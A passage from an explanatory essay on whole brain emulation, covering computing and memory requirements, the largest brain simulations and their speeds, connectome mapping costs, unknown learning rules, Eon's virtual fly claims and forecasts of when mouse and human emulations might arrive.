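An emulation's memory must be fast enough as well as large enough. With one spike per synapse per second and 64 bytes moved for each spike, the chips have to move about 1.1 × 10^16 bytes a second. The essay concludes that memory speed is no longer a constraint, but its own numbers leave little margin. Because spikes arrive at scattered addresses, the essay estimates that chips would reach only 10–30% of their normal memory speed. The emulation would then need 12,000 to 36,000 H100s, or three times as many if neurons fired three times a second.

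The links between chips are another constraint. *Telling neuronal apples from oranges* (2019), which modelled the performance of several kinds of brain simulation, found that network delay and memory speed become severe bottlenecks for all of them as the number of neurons grows. The delay is probably a bigger problem than the amount of data. In a 2023 talk, Andregg, the founder of an optical-computing company, put the price of networking equipment at $10 per gigabit per second. If every spike had to travel separately to every synapse as a 64-bit message, the equipment would cost about $110 million, a tenth of the price of 44,000 H100s. But no amount of spending can eliminate the delay, and the chips have to exchange spikes within each fraction of a millisecond.

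### What the scenarios leave out

Both of the 2025 scenarios lack long-term learning, so the emulated person could not form new memories, a condition Sandberg and Bostrom compare to severe amnesia. Adding long-term learning raises the computing requirement, though not by much if existing models of learning are good enough. A common rule strengthens or weakens a synapse according to the timing of spikes on either side, and simulating it for the whole brain takes about 10^16 FLOP/s. Processes that last minutes or hours need only occasional updates. A model that follows the calcium level in every synapse could double the original 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s or, with very short time steps, raise it fivefold. The computer memory needed would roughly double whichever learning model is used.

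Simulating chemical signalling could add almost nothing to the computing needed, or a great deal. If the emulation only needs the average concentration of substances such as dopamine and serotonin in each cube of tissue 10 micrometres wide, the brain has about 1.4 × 10^12 such cubes, a hundred times fewer than it has synapses. Tracking 100 substances in each cube, with 100 updates a second at 10 FLOP per update, would take 1.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s. But if the emulation has to follow molecules inside every part of every neuron, it would need 10^25 FLOP/s, the figure for level 6 of the roadmap.

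Simulating glial cells, the brain cells that are not neurons, would also raise the estimate by an unknown amount. Almost no brain models include them, and data on them are even scarcer than data on neurons, according to a reply to readers on Asimov Press, which published Schons's article. Their signals are mostly slower than spikes, so a model could update them less often.

Simulating neurons in more detail would increase the total computing by more than it would in the 2025 calculation. In that calculation, synapses made up 98% of the computing, so the number of compartments per neuron hardly mattered. If the program updates synapses only when spikes occur, neurons make up nearly all of the computing. Going from five compartments to 500 would then raise the total about a hundredfold, to 3 × 10^19 FLOP/s, and cancel the whole reduction from updating synapses less often.

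The emulation would also need a body and surroundings. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a convincing environment would take several hundred trillion FLOP/s and a body about a hundred trillion. Together, that is less than 1% of the lowest of the 2025 and 2026 estimates for the brain.

More efficient neuron models could reduce the computing needed. Eugene Izhikevich's model has only two variables and takes 13 FLOP per simulated millisecond, compared with 1,200 for Hodgkin–Huxley by the same count, and it can reproduce slightly more of the firing patterns on Izhikevich's list. It does not represent the underlying biology, so whether it could replace the detailed equations depends on how much of that biology affects the rest of the brain. If it could, arithmetic would become a minor part of the requirement, but storing the synapses would still take several petabytes.

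## How fast the largest brain simulations run

Researchers have simulated networks with as many neurons as the human brain, but nobody has reported running one in real time. The fastest simulation with a published speed, from 2024, took about two minutes to simulate each second of brain activity. Its real-time factor, the computing time divided by the simulated time, was about 120. A factor below 1 means a simulation runs faster than real time.

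### The largest runs so far

In 2009, IBM simulated 1.6 billion neurons on a Blue Gene supercomputer. In 2012 it simulated 530 billion, six times as many as the human brain has, but these were the very simple neurons of a chip IBM was designing. In 2013, Japanese and German researchers used Japan's K computer to run a randomly wired network of 1.73 billion neurons, and simulating one second of its activity took 40 minutes.

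The 2024 run simulated the Digital Brain, an 86-billion-neuron model by Wenlian Lu and others. *CerebroSim*, by Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), describes a network with the same number of neurons and twice as many synapses. The network ran on China's LineShine, the fastest supercomputer in the world in June 2026, according to Maruccia's *China just built the world's most powerful supercomputer* (2026).

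Two recent simulations are much smaller but follow the anatomy of animal brains more closely. Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, simulated parts of a macaque's cortex. The Allen Institute in Seattle and its Japanese partners simulated a whole mouse cortex on the supercomputer Fugaku in 2025. The mouse model divides each neuron into many compartments, while all the others treat a neuron as a single point.

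| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron model | Hardware | Real-time factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, 2009 | 1.6 billion | 8.9 trillion | Point | 147,456 processors | about 640 |
| IBM, 2012 | 530 billion | 137 trillion | Point | 1.6 million processor cores | about 1,500 |
| K computer, 2013 | 1.73 billion | 10.4 trillion | Point | 82,944 processors | about 2,400 |
| Digital Brain, 2024 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Point | 14,012 GPUs | about 120 |
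| Macaque visual cortex, 2025 | 4.13 million | 24.2 billion | Point | 32 GPUs | 15 |
| Mouse cortex, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | Many compartments | 145,728 Fugaku nodes | – |
| CerebroSim, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Point | 18,432 LineShine nodes | – |

The last two rows list no speed. The Allen Institute says that watching its model is like watching biology in real time, but this refers to the model's level of detail, not its speed. The main phase of the CerebroSim tests took about 2,900 seconds of computing, but the paper does not report how many seconds of brain activity this covered.

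The other speeds are only roughly comparable. A network runs more slowly when its neurons fire more often, and IBM's 2009 figure assumes one spike per neuron per second. Small differences in setup can also change the results. *Continuous benchmarking* (Vogelsang, Lober and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at Jülich Research Centre in Germany got significantly different results from the same tests with supposedly identical settings, and in some cases needed months to find the cause.

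These differences make it hard to extrapolate a date for a real-time run. Network size multiplied by speed was about 90 times as high for the Digital Brain as for the K computer eleven years earlier, which is growth by a factor of 1.5 a year. At that rate, the remaining 120-fold gap would take about 12 years to close. But the Digital Brain's figure was only 4.5 times that of IBM's 2012 run, and at that rate closing the gap would take almost 40 years.

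### What the Jülich group ran and what it estimated

The macaque model of Golosio and colleagues covers 32 areas of cortex involved in vision. Each area is represented by a patch of one square millimetre, which had its own Nvidia V100 GPU. Simulating ten seconds of activity took about 150 seconds, an average real-time factor of 15, compared with 16 before. The group's main advance was in building the network before the simulation starts, which took 56 seconds instead of 686.

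The group also ran a randomly wired network on the Italian supercomputer Leonardo. The largest version had 230 million neurons and 2.6 trillion synapses, on 1,024 GPUs. The computing centre's rules limited bigger runs, so the researchers estimated what would happen on more GPUs. They had four GPUs each build one share of a much larger network, as if other GPUs were building the rest, and measured the memory and time this took. No neuron fired in these tests, so they did not measure simulation speed.

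The group concluded from the memory measurements that a network of 2 × 10^10 neurons and 10^14 synapses would fit on JUPITER, Jülich's new supercomputer. That is about as many neurons as the human cortex has, or a quarter of the number in the whole brain. The network may have less than a third of the cortex's synapses, because the paper describes a network of 3.5 × 10^13 connections as roughly a tenth of the human cortex.

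In the news report *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer*, Tangermann writes that the team "demonstrated" that a network of this size could run on JUPITER. The paper contains only the estimate, and no full run seems to have followed by early December 2026. CerebroSim has since reached 10^14 synapses on LineShine.

### Why more chips don't always mean more speed

In each time step, usually 0.1 milliseconds, every chip updates its neurons and records which ones fired. It then sends those spikes to the chips that hold the receiving neurons, and adds the spikes it receives to its neurons' inputs. A chip can't safely start the next step until all the spikes due in that step have arrived, because a single missing spike might change whether a neuron fires.

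The speed of the simulation is therefore:

**speed relative to real time = step length ÷ (computing time per step + exchange time per step)**

Adding chips reduces the computing time, because each chip handles fewer neurons and synapses. But it doesn't reduce the exchange time, and may increase it, because each chip has to communicate with more of the others.

If the network grows along with the number of chips, the work per chip stays the same and the simulation barely slows down. When the CerebroSim researchers went from 144 nodes to 18,432 and enlarged the network to match, the main phase took only about 10% longer. Speeding up a network of fixed size is harder. For a network half the size of the brain, four times as many nodes made the simulation 3.7 times as fast. Doubling the number of nodes from there made it only 1.5 times as fast, because the nodes finished computing before the spikes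 arrived.

The messages are also too small to use a supercomputer's network efficiently. In the CerebroSim network they average 357 bytes, while the supercomputer's links work best with packets of 4,000 to 8,000 bytes. CerebroSim bundles messages that are going the same way and sends the most urgent ones first, which made the whole program 1.6 to 3.6 times as fast as a version with standard communication software. Even so, a supercomputer's peak speed is a poor guide to how fast it can simulate a brain. With these improvements, CerebroSim performed 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s on nodes with a combined peak of 2.2 × 10^18, or about 1% of peak, compared with 30–50% for large AI training runs.

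### Could an emulation run faster than real time?

The exchange of spikes limits an emulation's speed. Suppose a brain-sized network needs 1,000 microseconds of computing per step on 1,000 chips, and the exchange always takes 10 microseconds. Adding chips can shorten the computing, but no step can take less than 10 microseconds.

| Chips | Computing per step | Exchange per step | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
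| 1,000 | 1,000 µs | 10 µs | 0.1× real time |
| 10,000 | 100 µs | 10 µs | 0.9× |
| 100,000 | 10 µs | 10 µs | 5× |
| 1,000,000 | 1 µs | 10 µs | 9× |

The first hundredfold increase in chips makes the simulation about 50 times as fast. The next tenfold increase less than doubles the speed, and no number of chips would make the simulation run faster than 10 times real time.

At 100 times real time, a simulation step of 0.1 milliseconds has to finish in one microsecond. A single network hop on LineShine takes 1.07 microseconds, so no spike could arrive before the step ended. At 5 times real time, a step can take 20 microseconds, enough for 18 successive hops. CerebroSim works best when it passes messages along a three-dimensional grid, where a spike may need three hops. Three hops take 3.2 microseconds, which would limit the speed to about 31 times real time even if computing took no time.

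If chips must exchange spikes at every step, a speed of about 5 times real time therefore looks possible with current networks, given enough chips, but 100 times does not. Chips don't always have to exchange spikes that often, because a spike takes time to travel through the brain and a simulator only has to deliver it before it would have arrived. If the shortest delay between neurons on different chips were one millisecond, the chips could exchange spikes every ten steps. At 100 times real time, each exchange could then take 10 microseconds, enough time for nine hops.

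In the CerebroSim network, the average delay between processes is 76 steps, but the shortest is one step. A designer would have to keep neurons with very short delays between them on the same chip, which is difficult because each neuron connects to thousands of others.

Chips can also run ahead without waiting and correct their mistakes afterwards. *OACM* (Feng, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a model of a marmoset monkey's brain. If a spike arrives late, the program returns the affected neuron to its earlier state and recalculates the steps since then. It also sends out "anti-spikes" to cancel any spikes the neuron should not have fired. Together with faster communication, this made the program up to 1.4 times as fast as the simulator it was built on, using up to 174 nodes, which is a useful gain but far short of a hundredfold speedup.

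Even if the exchange took no time, an emulation running at 100 times real time would need about 100 times as much computing power and memory bandwidth. By the earlier estimate, moving synapse data in real time takes 12,000 to 36,000 H100s, so the faster emulation would need 1.2 to 3.6 million.

### Memory on the chip and neuromorphic hardware

Small networks already run much faster than real time. The standard test is a model of one square millimetre of cortex, with 77,169 neurons and about 300 million synapses. Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues reported running it at a record 22.7 times real time in *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (October 2026). They used four chips from the British company Graphcore. Each chip has 1,472 cores, and each core has its own small memory, any part of which it can read quickly.

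The paper compares this with the best earlier results for the same network:

| Hardware | Year | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| SpiNNaker (neuromorphic) | 2019 | 1.0× real time |
| Two servers with ordinary processors | 2022 | 1.9× |
| One Nvidia RTX 4090 GPU | 2023 | 3.7× |
| 35 boards with reprogrammable chips | 2023 | 20× |
| Four Graphcore chips | 2026 | 22.7× |

When Schöfmann and colleagues used eight Graphcore chips instead of four, the top speed fell to 15.6 times real time. Only four chips fit in one machine, so the larger setup had to send spikes between machines, which took more time than the extra cores saved. Delivering spikes to synapses took the most time, and updating the neurons took the least.

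Each Graphcore chip has fast on-chip memory, but only about 0.9 gigabytes of it. The program uses 7 bytes per synapse, so a human brain with 1.7 × 10^14 synapses would need 1.2 petabytes, or about 1.3 million chips. The simulation already slowed down when it went from four chips to eight, so its record speed for a square millimetre of cortex is weak evidence of how fast a whole brain would run. Schöfmann and colleagues say that even the macaque model would be hard to fit. They suggest using the chips for long studies of small networks that learn, because the chips can simulate a full day of activity in about an hour.

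Neuromorphic chips imitate the way neurons communicate, using special circuits for sending spikes, but these circuits also restrict the models the chips can run. SpiNNaker's designers intended it for time steps of one millisecond, and with steps of 0.1 milliseconds it first ran the test network 20 times slower than real time. It reached real time a year later, after researchers redistributed the work to suit this network. BrainScaleS-2, which models neurons with analogue circuits, has room for 131,072 synapses per chip, so the square millimetre of cortex would need more than 2,000 chips.

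The Graphcore system used 13 billionths of a joule each time it delivered a spike to a synapse. If a brain-sized network could run in real time at the same efficiency, with each synapse carrying one spike a second, it would draw about 2.2 megawatts, compared with the brain's 20 watts.

### Brain-sized networks are not emulations

The brain-sized simulations have roughly the right number of neurons, but not the wiring of any particular brain. For CerebroSim, the researchers used MRI scans to divide the brain into about 20,000 small blocks and to determine how many neurons each block contains and how likely the blocks are to connect to each other. Each block holds about 4 million neurons on average. The program chose their individual connections at random and drew the strength and delay of each synapse from a bell curve. A different random seed would have produced a different network with the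 same statistics.

An emulation would have to reproduce a brain's actual connections and their strengths. Thomas Nowotny, who works on brain simulation at the University of Sussex, said in Tangermann's report that even if researchers can make simulations the size of a brain, "we can't make simulations of the brain."

The mouse model is closer to biology because it uses the Allen Institute's measurements of cell types and of the connections between regions. But it covers only the cortex, and it doesn't copy the synapses of an individual mouse.

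The tests of these models are also much weaker than those an emulation would need. Feng and colleagues show that a sample of 5,638 CerebroSim neurons fires steadily in the normal version and more irregularly in a version meant to represent epilepsy. They acknowledge a mismatch between the output of such simulations and real brain scans. Their network received random background signals instead of input from a body, and nobody tested whether it could see, remember or decide anything.

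Random wiring also makes a simulation easier to run. CerebroSim can recreate a neuron's synapses from a short formula whenever the neuron fires, so it doesn't have to store them. In a smaller test, this and a more compact index cut memory use to 22% of the original. The Digital Brain doesn't store individual synapses either. An emulation couldn't use this shortcut, because no formula would reproduce a particular person's synapses. CerebroSim's synapses also never change, whereas an emulation that learned would have to keep updating its synapses. An emulation would therefore probably run more slowly than these simulations on the same hardware.

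## What brain emulation waits for besides computing

Nobody has a convincing emulation of a roundworm or a fruit fly, even though computers are powerful enough for both. Schons estimates that a single chip from the 1980s could have run about 2,000 simple digital neurons, and the roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302. A gaming computer can now run a network as large as a fruit fly's brain. An emulation also needs a connectome, a map of the connections in one brain, and rules for how the neurons respond to signals and change with experience.

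| Animal | Neurons | Connections mapped | Cost of a complete map | Best model so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 302 | all, since 1986 | about $5 million | crawls but can't learn |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 in the brain | all, since 2024 | about $14 million | a few reactions, can't learn |
| Mouse | 70 million | about a cubic millimetre | $100 million to $21 billion | cortex only, with estimated wiring |
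| Human | 86 billion | about a cubic millimetre | about $100 billion | right number of neurons, mostly random wiring |

The worm and fly costs are the number of neurons multiplied by Schons's prices per neuron, which are $16,500 for the first worm map and about $100 for recent work on small animals. The mouse and human figures are projections.

### Mapping the connections

To map a brain, researchers preserve it with chemicals after death, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software traces every neuron from slice to slice. People then correct its mistakes, such as splitting one neuron into pieces or merging two into one.

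This proofreading takes most of the labour. The first complete map of a fly's brain took 33 person-years of proofreading (Mineault, 2026, *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*). A map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, was published in September 2026 (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*). It covers more than 166,000 neurons, a record (Januszewski and Jain, 2026, *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience*). MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* puts the labour at 44 person-years. At 2,000 working hours a year, both maps took about half an hour per neuron, so the newer one shows no saving in human work per neuron.

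A mouse neuron is much larger and can take 40 hours or more to proofread. In 2023, the Wellcome Trust estimated that a full mouse map would cost $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for proofreading, and take up to 17 years. Schons now thinks about five years and $100 million could be enough, though elsewhere in the same essay he estimates that the first map would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

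His lower figure relies on three recent advances. Expansion microscopy uses a polymer to swell the tissue up to twenty times, so ordinary light microscopes can photograph it. Protein "barcodes" give each neuron its own colour. Google's tracing software PATHFINDER cuts human proofreading by a factor of about 80, which would reduce the cost for a rodent neuron from roughly $1,000 to $12.50. Mapping a mouse brain for a billion dollars would require a total cost of about $10 per neuron, so that goal looks close.

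Mapping the human brain is much further off. At $12.50 per neuron, proofreading the map would cost over a trillion dollars. Schons's estimate of about $100 billion for a first human map assumes that software does almost all the proofreading. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* puts the cost of the microscopes alone at about $100 billion with electron microscopy and perhaps $4 billion with expansion microscopy. The cheaper option depends on imaging swollen tissue with faster optics that don't yet have the necessary resolution.

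### Finding the rules

A connectome gives the number of connections between two neurons. As Mineault explains, it leaves out the exact strength and delay of each synapse and the electrical properties of each neuron. Researchers have to estimate these from recordings of living brains, which are far from complete. The largest recordings, in mice, cover about a million neurons, sampled 20 times a second. Recording a whole mouse brain at 200 times a second would produce 700 times as much data, and a whole human brain 860,000 times as much.

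Even the worm's neurons are difficult to record. The best recordings cover about half of them for a few minutes while the worm is held still, and less than a third when it moves freely, because its head swings too fast for the software to follow. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Schons takes up the common objection that scientists have had the worm's wiring since 1986 and still have no convincing digital worm. The missing recordings are a good explanation for this. They also mean that a finished wiring map of a mouse or human brain would not be enough to produce an emulation.

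The most useful data combine a recording and a map from the same animal. One collaboration recorded 70,000 neurons in a single zebrafish larva and then scanned its brain, at a cost of more than $10 million since 2019. Zanichelli and colleagues note that even data like these may not determine the model's settings, because passive recordings often fit different settings equally well. Experimenters also need to switch individual neurons on and off and watch how the rest of the brain responds.

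It is harder to find out how neurons change than how they respond to inputs. They respond within milliseconds, and biologists have tested equations for these responses over decades. Synapses strengthen or weaken over minutes to hours, and the brain forms and removes them over days to weeks. To learn the rules for these slower changes, researchers would like to watch the same synapses for days in an intact brain. But the microscopes that can resolve synapses throughout a brain require dead tissue, so they can capture each brain at only one moment.

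The essay on the AI transition argues that the brain's learning rules depend on molecular detail, because sleep loss, antidepressants, sedatives and small genetic differences all affect memory or behaviour. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might therefore drift from the original person, much as someone changes under long-term medication. This evidence is suggestive but doesn't isolate the learning rules, because some of these drugs also change how neurons respond from moment to moment.

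One way to find the learning rules is to grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them and measure what changed. The essay estimates that a million such measurements would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion. Nobody knows how many measurements are needed. Most of this cost would probably be paid only once, since people seem to differ more in their wiring than in their learning rules.

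### Eon's virtual fly

In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean itself and eats. The company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly."

Eon Systems' own account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest. Eon joined existing models of a fly's brain and body in a loop that repeats every 15 milliseconds. Events in the virtual world, such as touching sugar, activate sensory neurons in a brain model of about 140,000 simplified neurons. The program then reads the activity of a few neurons that carry commands to the body, and controllers trained to imitate real flies turn these commands into movements. Eon's staff set by hand how strongly each command neuron affects the body. The displayed visual activity hardly influences what the fly does, and Eon calls it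 "decorative".

The virtual fly also can't learn. Eon lists learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger among the things largely missing. A real fly's response to sugar depends on whether it has just eaten and what it has experienced before.

Preserving Hope's *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that a short script could replace the brain model by making the fly groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk. The video would look much the same, because the controllers already produce the movements for each action. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord produce those movements, and Eon's model has none of them.

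In *The digital sphinx*, Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington tested a related weakness. They connected a model of a worm's nervous system to a virtual fly body and trained a separate network to translate between the two. The fly still walked. In The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*, the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga suspects that a random network might have worked in Eon's model too. The Transmitter reports that Eon used similar training to join its model's parts, but Eon says the connections were chosen by hand. Either way, realistic walking is not evidence of a realistic brain. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, conceded that the company's model is "not a full blown copy of a fly".

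The brain model itself, which Shiu and others published in 2024 before Eon gave it a body, has better support. It used the same settings for every neuron and scaled the strength of all the connections by a single number, fitted by trial and error. It could still predict which neurons respond to sugar and which pathways control feeding and grooming. A fly's wiring therefore carries a good deal of information about simple reactions. Wiring may carry less in mammals, whose brains depend more on learning.

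The 2026 map of the male fly could fill one gap, since it includes the nerve cord. Hobbyists quickly used it to make virtual flies play video games. Mineault looked for the code behind these demonstrations and found that most of those whose code he could find did not run a full loop from sensing to movement. The fly in one rhythm game had been trained on a single track and couldn't play others.

### Dates for mouse and human

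Schons expects an accurate emulation of a fly or a larval zebrafish between about 2029 and 2034. If that succeeds, he thinks a convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these estimates optimistic. Costs could be ten times higher, and the dates could slip by ten years for the mouse and 20 to 50 years for the human, to as late as the 2090s.

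These would be generic brains assembled from many people's data, not copies of particular people. The essay on the AI transition broadly accepts Schons's dates but interprets his endpoint as a brain with fixed synapses, which might behave plausibly for only seconds or minutes. That may misread Schons, who lists changes in wiring among what an emulation must include. If his endpoint does include them, his date depends on someone finding the learning rules by then.

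The Allen Institute also expects fly and zebrafish emulations in three to eight years and a human one in a few decades, but this isn't independent support, because its researcher Anton Arkhipov worked on the same 2025 report as Schons. Eon has a far more ambitious plan to emulate a mouse brain within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. But no complete mouse connectome exists, and a US National Institutes of Health programme aims to scan only a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028.

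Confident dates for brain emulation warrant caution. In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram promised a simulation of a human brain within ten years, according to Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*.

### What an emulation would cost to run

The essay on the AI transition compares its running cost of $40,000 an hour, for 20,000 H100-equivalents at $2 each, with $200 an hour for a skilled worker. If price-performance keeps growing by a factor of 1.49 a year, closing the 200-fold gap takes:

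**log(200) ÷ log(1.49) ≈ 13 years**

The wait could be longer, because 20,000 chips are enough only if the program can safely delete weak synapses. With 44,000 chips at $3 an hour each, the wait would be about 16 years.

The example also leaves out the cost of creating the emulation. Spreading $20 billion over 1,000 copies that run nonstop for ten years adds about $230 an hour to each, which is more than the skilled worker earns. Those copies would need 20 million H100-equivalents, and the world had about 15 million in January 2026.

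An employer would compare the emulation with other AI systems as well as with a person. The essay estimates that emulations would cost orders of magnitude more than AI for the same work.

### Does emulation set a latest date?

Building an emulation seems to require no theory of intelligence, because engineers would copy a brain that already works. On this argument, human-level AI can arrive no later than the first human emulation, even if every other approach fails. The human brain shows that the goal is physically possible, and progress towards mapping it is easy to measure. The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen about 165-fold since the first worm map, although that figure compares different animals.

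Brain emulation needs a theory of how neurons work in place of a theory of intelligence. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap assumed that engineers would know the local rules by which a brain's state changes, but the rules for learning are still unknown. An emulation without them could not learn a new job or remember this morning's instructions, so it would not be human-level AI in any useful sense. Nobody knows how much biological detail the rules must include, and finer detail raises the computing requirement by many orders of magnitude. If human-level AI must also be cheaper than a human worker, the cost of running an emulation could delay it by another decade or more.

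Many people also expect AI to arrive before brain emulation. The essay's author expects AGI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten. AI could then speed up emulation by taking over proofreading and designing experiments. The essay allows 3 to 12 months to find the rules, 2 to 4 months to test the method on mice and 2 to 4 months to scan a human brain, for a total of 7 to 20 months if nothing goes badly wrong. Its summary more cautiously gives several years. Schons doubts that AI would help so much, because the work has dozens of steps that depend on one another, many of them limited by the chemistry of preparing tissue.

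If AI arrives before brain emulation, say in 2035, a latest date of 2090 is still correct but has no practical importance. The latest date would matter most if AI research stalled, but the software that traces neurons might then stall too. Schons's cost estimates depend on that software, so the latest date would probably move later in the case where forecasters need it.
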